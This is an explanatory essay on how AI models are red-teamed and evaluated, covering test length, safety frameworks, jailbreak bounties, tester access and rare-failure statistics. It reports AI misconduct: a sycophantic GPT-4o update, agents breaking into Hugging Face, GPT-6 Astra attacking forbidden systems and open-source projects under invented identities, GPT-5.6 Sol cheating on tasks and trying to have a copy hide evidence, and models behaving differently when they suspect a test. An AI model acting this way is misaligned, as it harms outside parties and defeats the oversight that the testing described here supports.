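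As the easy flaws disappear, a test of fixed length becomes less informative. Suppose a red team breaks in every year for five years and fails in the sixth. The defences have probably improved, but the team may now need three weeks instead of one. DOT&E reported in 2022 that red teams had been unable to break into the headquarters networks of at least two commands, or to move around in them when given access. This is encouraging, especially since being given access spared the teams the hardest part of the job, but the result would be much stronger evidence after a three-month attack than after a one-week exercise. DOT&E warned the following year that a persistent attacker was very likely to get through any outer defence "given enough time".

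The attackers behind the SolarWinds breach, which DOT&E cites as an example, stayed inside commercial networks for months by using new techniques and erasing signs of their presence. An organisation that expects such attackers can still start with a short test, which can find weak passwords it needs to fix anyway. But a week-long test that finds nothing doesn't show what the same attackers could do in several months.

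### Whether AI tools make testing cheaper

DOT&E has asked for automated attack tools since at least 2018, partly to make up for a shortage of testers. Automation had not ended that shortage by March 2026. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its newest annual report, the office still asks for more red teams and trained test staff. It also lists AI-based attack and defence among the subjects in which its cyber test teams need more expertise. The continued shortage is weak evidence about the tools, since a large department may be slow to adopt something that already works well elsewhere.

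Anyone claiming that AI has made testing ten times cheaper would also need to specify which flaws it finds. If a tool makes the search for every flaw in the worked example 20 times faster, a five-day test finds 23.9 flaws, as many as a 100-day test did before. If it speeds up the search for only the ten easiest flaws, the five-day test finds 12.5, an increase of less than one flaw. Either tool could produce an impressive report in the first hour, so to tell them apart, somebody would have to run them on systems with known flaws of varying difficulty and compare the full cost with that of a human team, including the time people spend checking false alarms.

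Attackers can use the same tools. If the 20-fold improvement helps both sides equally, an attacker with five days still has a 94% chance of finding a flaw that the five-day test missed, almost the same as the original 95%. The owner does better by using the tools before the attacker does, or by giving the tools access that an outsider doesn't have, such as to the source code and an employee's account.

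## How AI developers' threat models decide what red teams look for

When an AI developer orders a red-team test, it also writes most of the threat model. It decides which harms to worry about, who might cause them and how bad they would have to be to matter, and it bases the testers' instructions on those decisions.

Many of these decisions appear in a company's frontier safety framework, which explains how the company will check its most advanced ("frontier") models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

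### From a framework to a test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But OpenAI still applied the framework's thresholds to GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September.

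An area must meet five conditions to be on the list. There must be a plausible route from the AI's abilities to severe harm, and tests must be able to measure those abilities. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

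In biology, OpenAI assumes the attacker is a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches the High threshold if it meaningfully helps this person create a known biological or chemical threat. The harm OpenAI envisions at this level is terrorism by groups outside government. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the engineering itself once connected to laboratory equipment.

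Specialists then write questions about the threat, covering five stages from the first idea for a weapon to its release, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. Here a finding is a score above a level OpenAI set beforehand. A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the scores and can ask for a deeper investigation, which may include red-teaming by human experts.

The assumed attacker also determines how thoroughly testers try to draw out what a model can do. OpenAI aims to draw out everything this attacker could, so it tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best settings and supporting software. If the company planned to publish the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), testers should also retrain the model, because an attacker could. A test designed around a weaker attacker would take less work and probably produce a lower score.

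All of this measures what the model could do for an attacker without safeguards. Separate tests check the safeguards themselves, and a finding there is usually a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to give help it should refuse.

Suppose a tester notices that the model encourages a depressed user to stop taking medication. This is serious, but it has no bearing on whether a novice could make a weapon, and it would not count towards either threshold in the framework. OpenAI's other safety policies might cover it.

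### Attackers and harms in four frameworks

OpenAI's handling of persuasion shows how much depends on these definitions. Persuasion was one of the risks in the company's original framework, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Fortune). OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It kept its ban on political manipulation and continued to investigate misuse.

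Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies built similar products and faced similar attackers, so they probably made different choices because they disagreed about what such a framework is for.

OpenAI now covers manipulation in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the EU. The framework also covers loss of control, where people can't reliably direct a model or shut it down. It counts a risk as severe if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would meet that threshold but fall far short of the thousands of people in the Preparedness Framework's threshold.

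Even so, OpenAI has set no capability levels for manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for influence campaigns, since the fake accounts and their audience don't exist until people can use the model. But it leaves a red team working before launch with no threshold to test against.

OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. As with the signals equipment at the National Training Center, secrecy keeps testers away from something an enemy would want.

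The table also includes Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Framework | Assumed attackers | Harm that needs no attacker | Left out, or without a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Novices and experts seeking biological or chemical weapons; hackers | AI that speeds up its own development; a model that causes the listed harms by itself | Persuasion; nuclear weapons; harm to fewer than thousands of people, unless the economic damage is enormous |
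| OpenAI, Governance | Much the same, plus people running influence campaigns | Models that people can't direct or shut down | Capability levels for manipulation; most smaller incidents |
| Google DeepMind | People who use a model for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Models that undermine human control; faster AI research | Harm below a severe scale |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training; better-resourced teams with experts | Sabotage by the model; automated research | Harm below a catastrophic scale |

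All four leave out most of the everyday harm a chatbot could do to its user. The companies test for some of that harm under other policies, but usually without a published threshold that would require them to delay a launch.

### Choosing and briefing the testers

OpenAI has hired outside red teams since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company chooses and briefs them.

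OpenAI's staff usually make the initial choice of which subjects red teams test, because they have seen early results and have expectations about where the model has improved. Ideally, they pair each subject with a question about what could go wrong, who would be harmed, and who or what would cause the harm. For GPT-4, they prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and whether the model would seek power. For DALL-E 3, they were more concerned about misleading images and bias.

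Developers then look for testers who suit those subjects. For the launch of GPT-4o, a model that could speak as well as write, OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A group this varied will probably notice problems that a few engineers in San Francisco would miss, such as a phrase that is insulting only in Portuguese.

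When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often lets testers explore as they like. In a more structured test, it gives them subjects, threat models and a format for their results. The software also affects how people test, because a chat window encourages open exploration while a data-labelling tool leads them through specific tasks. For Astra's riskier cyber abilities, OpenAI planned to give outside testers guidance and security measures, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

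Testers usually record the prompt, the model's response, the type of problem and how serious they think it is. OpenAI's staff then decide whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the response violates it. If no policy applies, they can write one or change how they want the model to behave. If they do neither, the problem the tester reported does not become a company finding.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend turning good findings into automated tests. After human testers found gaps in DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts modeled on theirs. The company could then repeat the test on later versions with little effort. These tests resemble the Army's composite enemy, which analysts built from tactics they had already seen. If the first testers overlooked a problem, the thousands of prompts based on their work probably won't test for it either.

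Microsoft's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes a broader way to set the scope. Microsoft's testers first ask what a product can do and where people will use it, then work backwards from possible harms to the ways they might happen. They do not assume that the user is malicious, so they also look for failures an ordinary user could trigger. In one case they tested how a chatbot responds to someone in distress. In another, they found that an AI application processed videos with an outdated component, creating a conventional security hole that testers would have missed if they had been allowed only to talk to the model.

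### What a bounty pays for

A bounty makes the definition of a finding unusually clear because it specifies what the developer will pay for. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten of OpenAI's questions on biological and chemical safety. The prompt had to work in a new chat without setting off the company's moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success.

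Paying most for a universal jailbreak makes sense because someone could post it online, and thousands of people with no skill at jailbreaking could copy it. Those people are close to the novice described in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The terms also affect how testers spend their time. If a prompt has a 90% chance of working on each question, and the chances are independent, it has only a 35% chance of working on all ten. A tester who wants the $25,000 should therefore keep improving that prompt. Exploring a different weakness, or reporting that the model gives a worried parent bad advice about poisoning, would take time away from pursuing the prize.

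If nobody had won, OpenAI would have learned that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, at least for the people it accepted into the programme. It would have learned much less about a patient attacker who needs answers to only three of the questions and will use a different jailbreak for each.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model many people used through ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

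OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had made several changes to the model's training, one of which rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened another training signal that had limited the model's flattery.

OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's skills, such as mathematics and coding, and of the general quality of its conversation. The safety tests that could stop a launch were mostly about harm by malicious users, although the company also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The automated results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an experiment seemed to like it.

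OpenAI's own experts also talked to the model, and some thought it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk before and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The company had to choose between good test results and a few people's impressions, and it launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

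In terms of the earlier formula for a clean result, this was only partly a problem of scope. The automated tests could not have found the flaw, because nobody had included a test for it. But the experts were free to comment on anything, and they sensed that something was wrong. Their warning had little effect because OpenAI had no agreed way to weigh it against a score. The effect was similar to exercise control setting aside a success by Red, although nobody at OpenAI ordered that.

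The user experiment made matters worse because people often enjoy flattery, so the flaw could raise the model's score. Including ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision, because the experiment would have measured more precisely how much people liked the update.

Before deciding whether to launch, OpenAI could have asked the worried experts for twenty conversations that showed what bothered them, then compared the old and new versions of the model on the same prompts. That would probably have taken a day or two, and it might have helped the experts say specifically what was wrong. In OpenAI's defence, a company can't cancel a launch every time somebody dislikes a model's tone, and testers may have made similar remarks about other updates that turned out to be harmless.

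OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework ten days before the update. Even perfect testing under that framework would not have stopped the launch, because the framework covers whether a model could help someone build a weapon, break into a network or speed up AI research, not whether it flatters users.

### Harm without an attacker

A developer's threat model, like the written doctrine of an opposing force, describes an expected enemy in enough detail for different testers to run roughly the same test and compare the results. Both also focus testers' limited time on expected attacks. Planning for an enemy is enough for the Army, because its brigades train to fight one, but an AI model can also harm a user who only wants help, or do something nobody asked for.

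OpenAI now tests for more of this than it did in April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published account of the model's safety tests, includes results on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance from long conversations with simulated users. Other tests check how the model treats teenagers. In one test, OpenAI gives the model a task that requires a web search but no working search tool, then counts how often the model fails to admit that it couldn't search. Nobody is attacking the model in that test, so a red team that only imitated attackers would have no reason to run it.

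The model's own conduct is harder to test, because the number of things it could do wrong is almost unlimited. Developers often start with an incident that has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI then designed a test for the same kind of failure. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack.

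GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for a related kind of misconduct. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and watched for attacks on outsiders' open-source software, which anyone can use and contribute to. Astra carried out such an attack in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some of these, it invented identities and made useful contributions to a project to win its developers' trust before submitting malicious code.

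OpenAI and AISI both tested whether Astra would stay within its permitted targets during a hacking exercise. OpenAI found no violations, while AISI found dozens. OpenAI warns that its test covers only two planted systems and is limited evidence about other situations. AISI's result is also uncertain, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected the model's behavior. Still, anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result could easily have overestimated how reliably Astra stays within its permitted targets.

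Basing a threat model on the last accident is a good way to prevent a repeat, but the next accident may involve a different kind of target, as AISI's test did.

AISI also tried stating more explicitly that the internet was off limits. Attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500, so clear rules did not stop them every time. The Iowa courthouse testers got into trouble partly because of an ambiguous contract, and ambiguity can apparently be much more dangerous with an AI model.

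### Focused and open-ended testing

The main argument for a narrow threat model is that some harms are far worse than others. Suppose a week of expert testing would halve a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, preventing five deaths on average. If the same week could instead fix a flaw that would otherwise cause two deaths, the company should work on the unlikely attack. But if the chance of the attack is one in ten thousand, working on it prevents only half a death on average, and fixing the flaw is the better choice. Nobody knows the probability of a new kind of attack that precisely, so people who agree about the value of lives can still disagree about the scope.

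Also, few people can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, and Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need even more knowledge as models improve. Hiring a virologist to look for offensive content would waste her expertise. And letting many people search freely for weapons advice can spread the advice, or a jailbreak that produces it, to people who might misuse it.

The case for open-ended testing rests mostly on examples of what it has found. In DALL-E 3, testers with few instructions discovered gaps in OpenAI's protections against misleading images, sexual images and pictures of self-harm. Red teamers working on GPT-4 found that it could encode and decode text in ways that might hide its meaning, and OpenAI then designed new tests for this. Those testing GPT-4o's speech heard the model imitate the user's voice when it wasn't supposed to. That flaw could help a fraudster,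 but it could also alarm an ordinary user.

These examples show that people can find flaws that a list of known risks might omit. They don't show how much exploration finds per hour, or how often good instructions would have led to the same discoveries. OpenAI chose the examples, and it has no reason to publicise the weeks in which explorers found nothing. A company could measure the difference a detailed briefing makes by dividing similar testers into two groups and briefing only one. Reviewers who don't know which group made each finding would then rate how serious it is.

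Developers still have to make this choice when they automate testing. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI used automated testing on GPT-5.6 to search for universal jailbreaks, and hired outside experts to try creative attacks that the automated systems might not anticipate. For one set of tests on Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking AI that it had not used in Astra's training. This is a good check on whether the model has only learned to resist a familiar attacker. But all the prompts in that set were about biology, violence or cybersecurity, so the new attacker could raise *d* without raising *s* much.

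*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues more broadly that AI red teaming has narrowed from an exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in individual models. Its proposals, which draw on cybersecurity, include testing the whole system and how models, users and their surroundings affect each other. The payroll example shows why this could matter. The administrator's password was dangerous because of where somebody had stored it and who could get to the folder. Similarly, a model that gives slightly too much encouragement may be harmless in a coding tool but dangerous in an app for lonely teenagers. However, the paper's argument about what testing ought to cover would be much stronger with a count of the failures that model-only tests had missed.

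A company could assign most of its biologists to test against the weapons threshold and still give some testers a few days without a list of harms to look for. Before the test, it would also need to decide who has to respond to any vaguer concerns those testers raise, and what evidence would be enough to delay a launch.

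## The access, time and attempts given to outside testers of AI models

A developer can give its model to an outside tester, a person or organisation it does not employ. The developer still decides which version and what information the tester gets, and when the test has to end.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case that an auditor's level of access limits what an audit can find. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, and lets the auditor retrain it. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how the developer built and uses the model, such as its training data,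 code and internal test results.

As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading private models had black-box access and a few documents. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which audits AI models and would benefit from wider access. But the paper's argument rests mostly on which techniques need which kind of access, and readers can check that.

### What each kind of access can reveal

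Testers who have only the public product see what users see, so their tests realistically include the filters and other software around the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least this much access, and that the results match how the system behaves in practice. However, the testers can't tell whether a harmful request failed because the model refused or because a filter blocked an answer that the model had already started to write.

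Anthropic's tests of its own safeguards show how much a tester's access can matter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that check users' prompts and the model's answers for dangerous information about weapons. The researchers tested versions of the system with different parts switched on against a sample of prompts from earlier attacks. About 16% of the prompts worked on a model without safety training and 14% on a model with it. Adding the filter on prompts cut this to 2%, and adding the filter on answers as well cut it to 0.5%. An outsider attacking the finished product would have seen only the 0.5%, and would not have known that the filters provided nearly all the protection against these prompts.

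OpenAI's own staff measure dangerous abilities on versions of its models that almost never refuse requests. Outside testers who don't get such a version have to defeat the safeguards first. They may run out of time, or conclude that the model lacks an ability when it has only refused to use it.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can learn a lot from the raw text. The nonprofit METR (2026), which measures AI abilities, could read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model reasoned about the test environment. A tester who saw only the answers would have missed this.

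Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a small set of examples, can reveal abilities that the model doesn't normally show. Testers with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, so they guess less. They can also change what happens inside the model, which nobody can do through a chat window. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes experiments in which staff suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test and then repeated some of their audits.

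Internal documents can reveal incidents that testers would not discover even by studying a model's weights. OpenAI told METR about incidents during its own use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including some in which the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour.

Documents also let outsiders judge the developer's tests. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, using evidence that included the report, the system card and outside research. Anthropic claimed that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's assessment. Outsiders can't settle this by talking to the model, because the claim depends on how good the assessment is.

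### The access that testers report

The table shows the access, time and attempts that outside testers had for three models released in 2026. The entries for Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's system card and those for GPT-5.5 from The Decoder, a technology news site.

| Model | Tester | Time | Access | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 3 working days | An early version | Few sabotage scenarios, no other kinds of risk, and a model that may behave differently in tests |
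| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Began on 24 January; end not stated | Two early versions, the second from 26 January | Too little evidence for a formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | 6 hours to find one universal jailbreak | The safeguards meant for public use | Could not verify how well the final safeguards worked |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Not stated | The final version, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning and written answers to questions about risk | No robust measurement of ability, and little focus on the model's goals |

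The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested Opus 4.6 for biological and cyber risks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI, AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI attacked various versions of Anthropic's newer filters. Government testers may know things that a developer doesn't. Anthropic says it has a limited understanding of who might use a model to build weapons and what help they would need, partly because of restrictions on information.

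The public record covers only part of this testing. AISI had evaluated more than 30 models by the time of its first trends report and had shared the results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was the broadest in the table, but METR still couldn't reliably measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting the attempts in which it cheated as failures, which is METR's usual practice, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence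 interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these results robust.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misconduct, since this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. But if a later model misbehaves much less, it may have improved, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says that a traditional test before release can't distinguish between these, even with a perfect set of tasks, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

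### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, and both staff and outside groups had less time to test, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, whose title quotes a current tester.

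When a reporter asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could also cite its automated tests to defend some of the reduction. GPT-4 may be an unfair comparison, since a new generation of models probably needs more testing than a modest update. But people searching for new problems still need time to learn how a model behaves.

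Apollo had too little time to test Opus 4.6 before its launch. Apollo received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. The system card was already published by 6 February, when Anthropic first corrected it, so Apollo had less than two weeks.

In preliminary tests, Apollo found no serious misalignment, meaning no sign that the model was pursuing harmful goals of its own. But the model often said it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic agreed on a statement that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

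Apollo withheld its assessment because it couldn't resolve the problem of evaluation awareness in the time it had. Apollo did not say in its statement whether it had asked for more time. Running the same tests for another month might not have helped, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test would have passed them all. For such a model, *d* in the earlier formula for a clean result would be close to zero however many tests Apollo ran.

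AISI spent three working days on the same model and found no sabotage of safety research. The model mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when AISI showed it pairs of conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model. Anthropic's own work also suggested that the model often recognised tests without mentioning it, so the 2.3% rate is not very reassuring. AISI warned that the model might behave differently when it had a real opportunity for sabotage.

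AISI and Apollo made different but defensible decisions about what to publish. AISI gave a narrow result and stated its limits, while Apollo judged that readers would probably overinterpret any result it could give.

Time pressure affects the developer's own tests too. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. The company thinks this posed no significant risk with this model, but acknowledges that a misaligned model could interfere with its own evaluation and that hurried staff might accept changes they don't fully understand.

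### Two contests to break the same kind of safeguard

Even when outsiders have weeks instead of days, the result depends on who takes part and what counts as success. Anthropic ran two contests to break the filters described by Sharma and colleagues, first an invitation-only bounty and then, in February 2025, a public challenge. The table combines figures from the paper and from Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

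| | Closed bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About two months | One week |
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions to answer | Ten, on several kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after grading | An automatic grader |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Outcome | No jailbreak answered all ten questions | Four participants answered all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

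The public challenge probably tested a different system from the closed bounty, so the public's success within a week can't be compared directly with the selected testers' failure over two months. The closed bounty used a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it unappealing to most users. Anthropic then developed a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the share of requests refused, and the public challenge probably used something close to it. Attacks are much easier to block with a filter that refuses nearly half of all conversations than with one that has to let harmless chemistry questions through.

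The conditions also differed. People in the public challenge had fewer questions to answer, all on one subject, and could keep submitting answers to the automatic grader to see whether they were making progress. The numbers of participants aren't quite comparable either, because the 183 had each made at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times, while the 339 had each passed at least the first question.

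Some of the difference could also be luck. If the two systems were equally hard to break and testers found a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, there would be a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. So one success in the public challenge and none in the closed bounty is weak evidence that the public system was easier to break. The four public participants who answered every question are better evidence. If people in the closed bounty had finished at the same rate per hour, the chance of none of them finishing would have been less than 1%. This suggests that the system, the questions or the feedback made the public challenge easier, but it doesn't show which.

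Anthropic's bounty, like OpenAI's for GPT-5, prioritized universal jailbreaks. Simon Willison, who blogs about AI, objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. The paper gives some support for this. Nine of the 113 reports got substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions, when an answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question.

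Sharma and colleagues reply that someone without expertise needs reliable help with nearly every step of making a weapon. If there are ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a good answer to each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. This assumes the steps are independent and the attacker has no other source of help.

One report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak had instead exposed a fault in the software around the filters. The fault let some text through after a filter had flagged it. Anthropic would have missed this fault if it had given testers only the filter to attack, so more access to a system's parts doesn't replace testing the whole system.

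### Hours needed to break in

AISI records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This is more informative than whether they succeed, because by the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* they had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested. According to the UK government, the time needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), a member of the institute, says it rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months.

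The length of a test determines whether it can detect this improvement. If these are average times and testers succeed at a constant rate, an hour of testing will almost certainly break the weaker system but has only a 13% chance of breaking the stronger one. A 40-hour week of testing will almost certainly break both. Someone who learns only that each system failed a week-long test would think they were equally weak.

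The effort needed to defeat safeguards also varies by subject. Davies reports that it took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have presumably worked hardest on the harms in their threat models, so someone who tests only biology may overestimate the product's safety.

These hours aren't directly comparable with the thousands in Anthropic's bounty, because AISI's experts are professionals, while the bounty included motivated newcomers and tested an unusually strict prototype. A total such as "thousands of hours of testing" means little without some information about who did the testing and what they were attacking.

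### What a number of clean attempts can show

Some failures, such as occasional dangerous medical advice, happen without anyone trying to cause them. Testers can sample a model's answers and count these failures. If they find none, they can use the number of answers sampled to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate.

Suppose the failure occurs in a fraction *f* of uses. The chance that *n* independent attempts all miss it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5%:

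$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 attempts without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. If people use the model 10 million times, that still allows up to 10,000 failures. The tester would need 30 million attempts without a failure to lower that limit to one expected failure.

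Testers limited to a small number of runs can easily miss an important behaviour. Under AISI's clearer rules, for example, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders' software in 2 of 500 runs. If that is the true rate, a tester limited to 100 runs would have had a 67% chance of seeing no attacks.

The attempts also have to be independent. A tester who runs 30 prompts 100 times each makes 3,000 attempts, but if the failure depends mostly on the prompt, the tester has effectively sampled only 30 cases. Even if none of the attempts fail, up to about 10% of prompts could still cause the failure.

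The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use. A developer that tests only in English learns little about failures in Portuguese. The bound is harder to apply to attackers, because they look for inputs that make the model fail and then reuse them. In the public challenge, people needed more than 300,000 chats to produce one universal jailbreak, but anyone who learned of it could have used it immediately. For deliberate attacks, hours of skilled effort are a better measure than the number of attempts.

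### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testers can learn more from a small sample if they measure how close each prompt came to producing a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this probability for each prompt. Two prompts may both get a refusal when tried once, even if one would produce a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and the other once in a million. Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the method uses these to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

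To do this, the researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, a result from the statistics of extreme events suggests that the logarithm of this share falls roughly along a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. To predict the worst of 100,000 prompts, they find the score at which *S* equals 1/100,000 and convert it back into a probability.

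Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. A forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

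The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that figure and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. In absolute terms, the average error was less than two percentage points, because most of the probabilities were tiny. A developer could use such a forecast to decide where to test more, but it would be a poor reason to stop testing.

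The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model. In the experiments, the larger prompt sets were at most a thousand times the size of the test sets. A developer that tests 1,000 prompts and then receives a billion a day would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million.

Access affects the cost of these forecasts. Testers who can see the model's probabilities can calculate the chance of a specific harmful answer without generating any text. In a more realistic experiment, which checked whether the model's full answers contained useful instructions, the researchers had to generate at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. An outside tester with black-box access would likewise need the money and time to collect at least a million answers.

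### Why developers limit access

Developers want to protect their trade secrets, since a competitor with a model's weights or training methods could copy years of work. METR considers it very reasonable for a company to check outside reports for confidential details, and it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement. To widen access without leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights, or having them work in a secure room under a strict contract.

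These arrangements cost money, but they weaken the argument that secrecy requires black-box testing. When Google lobbied the EU in 2021, it went further and claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google also presented the two methods as alternatives, although an auditor can use both.

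Security is a stronger reason to limit access. A version without safeguards could help a criminal who breaks into the tester's account, and the model itself may cause trouble. AISI has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its own cyber tests, and in October 2026 it described security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. Developers therefore have good reason to ask how a tester will contain a model before they hand it over, and a tester with good containment has a strong case for more access.

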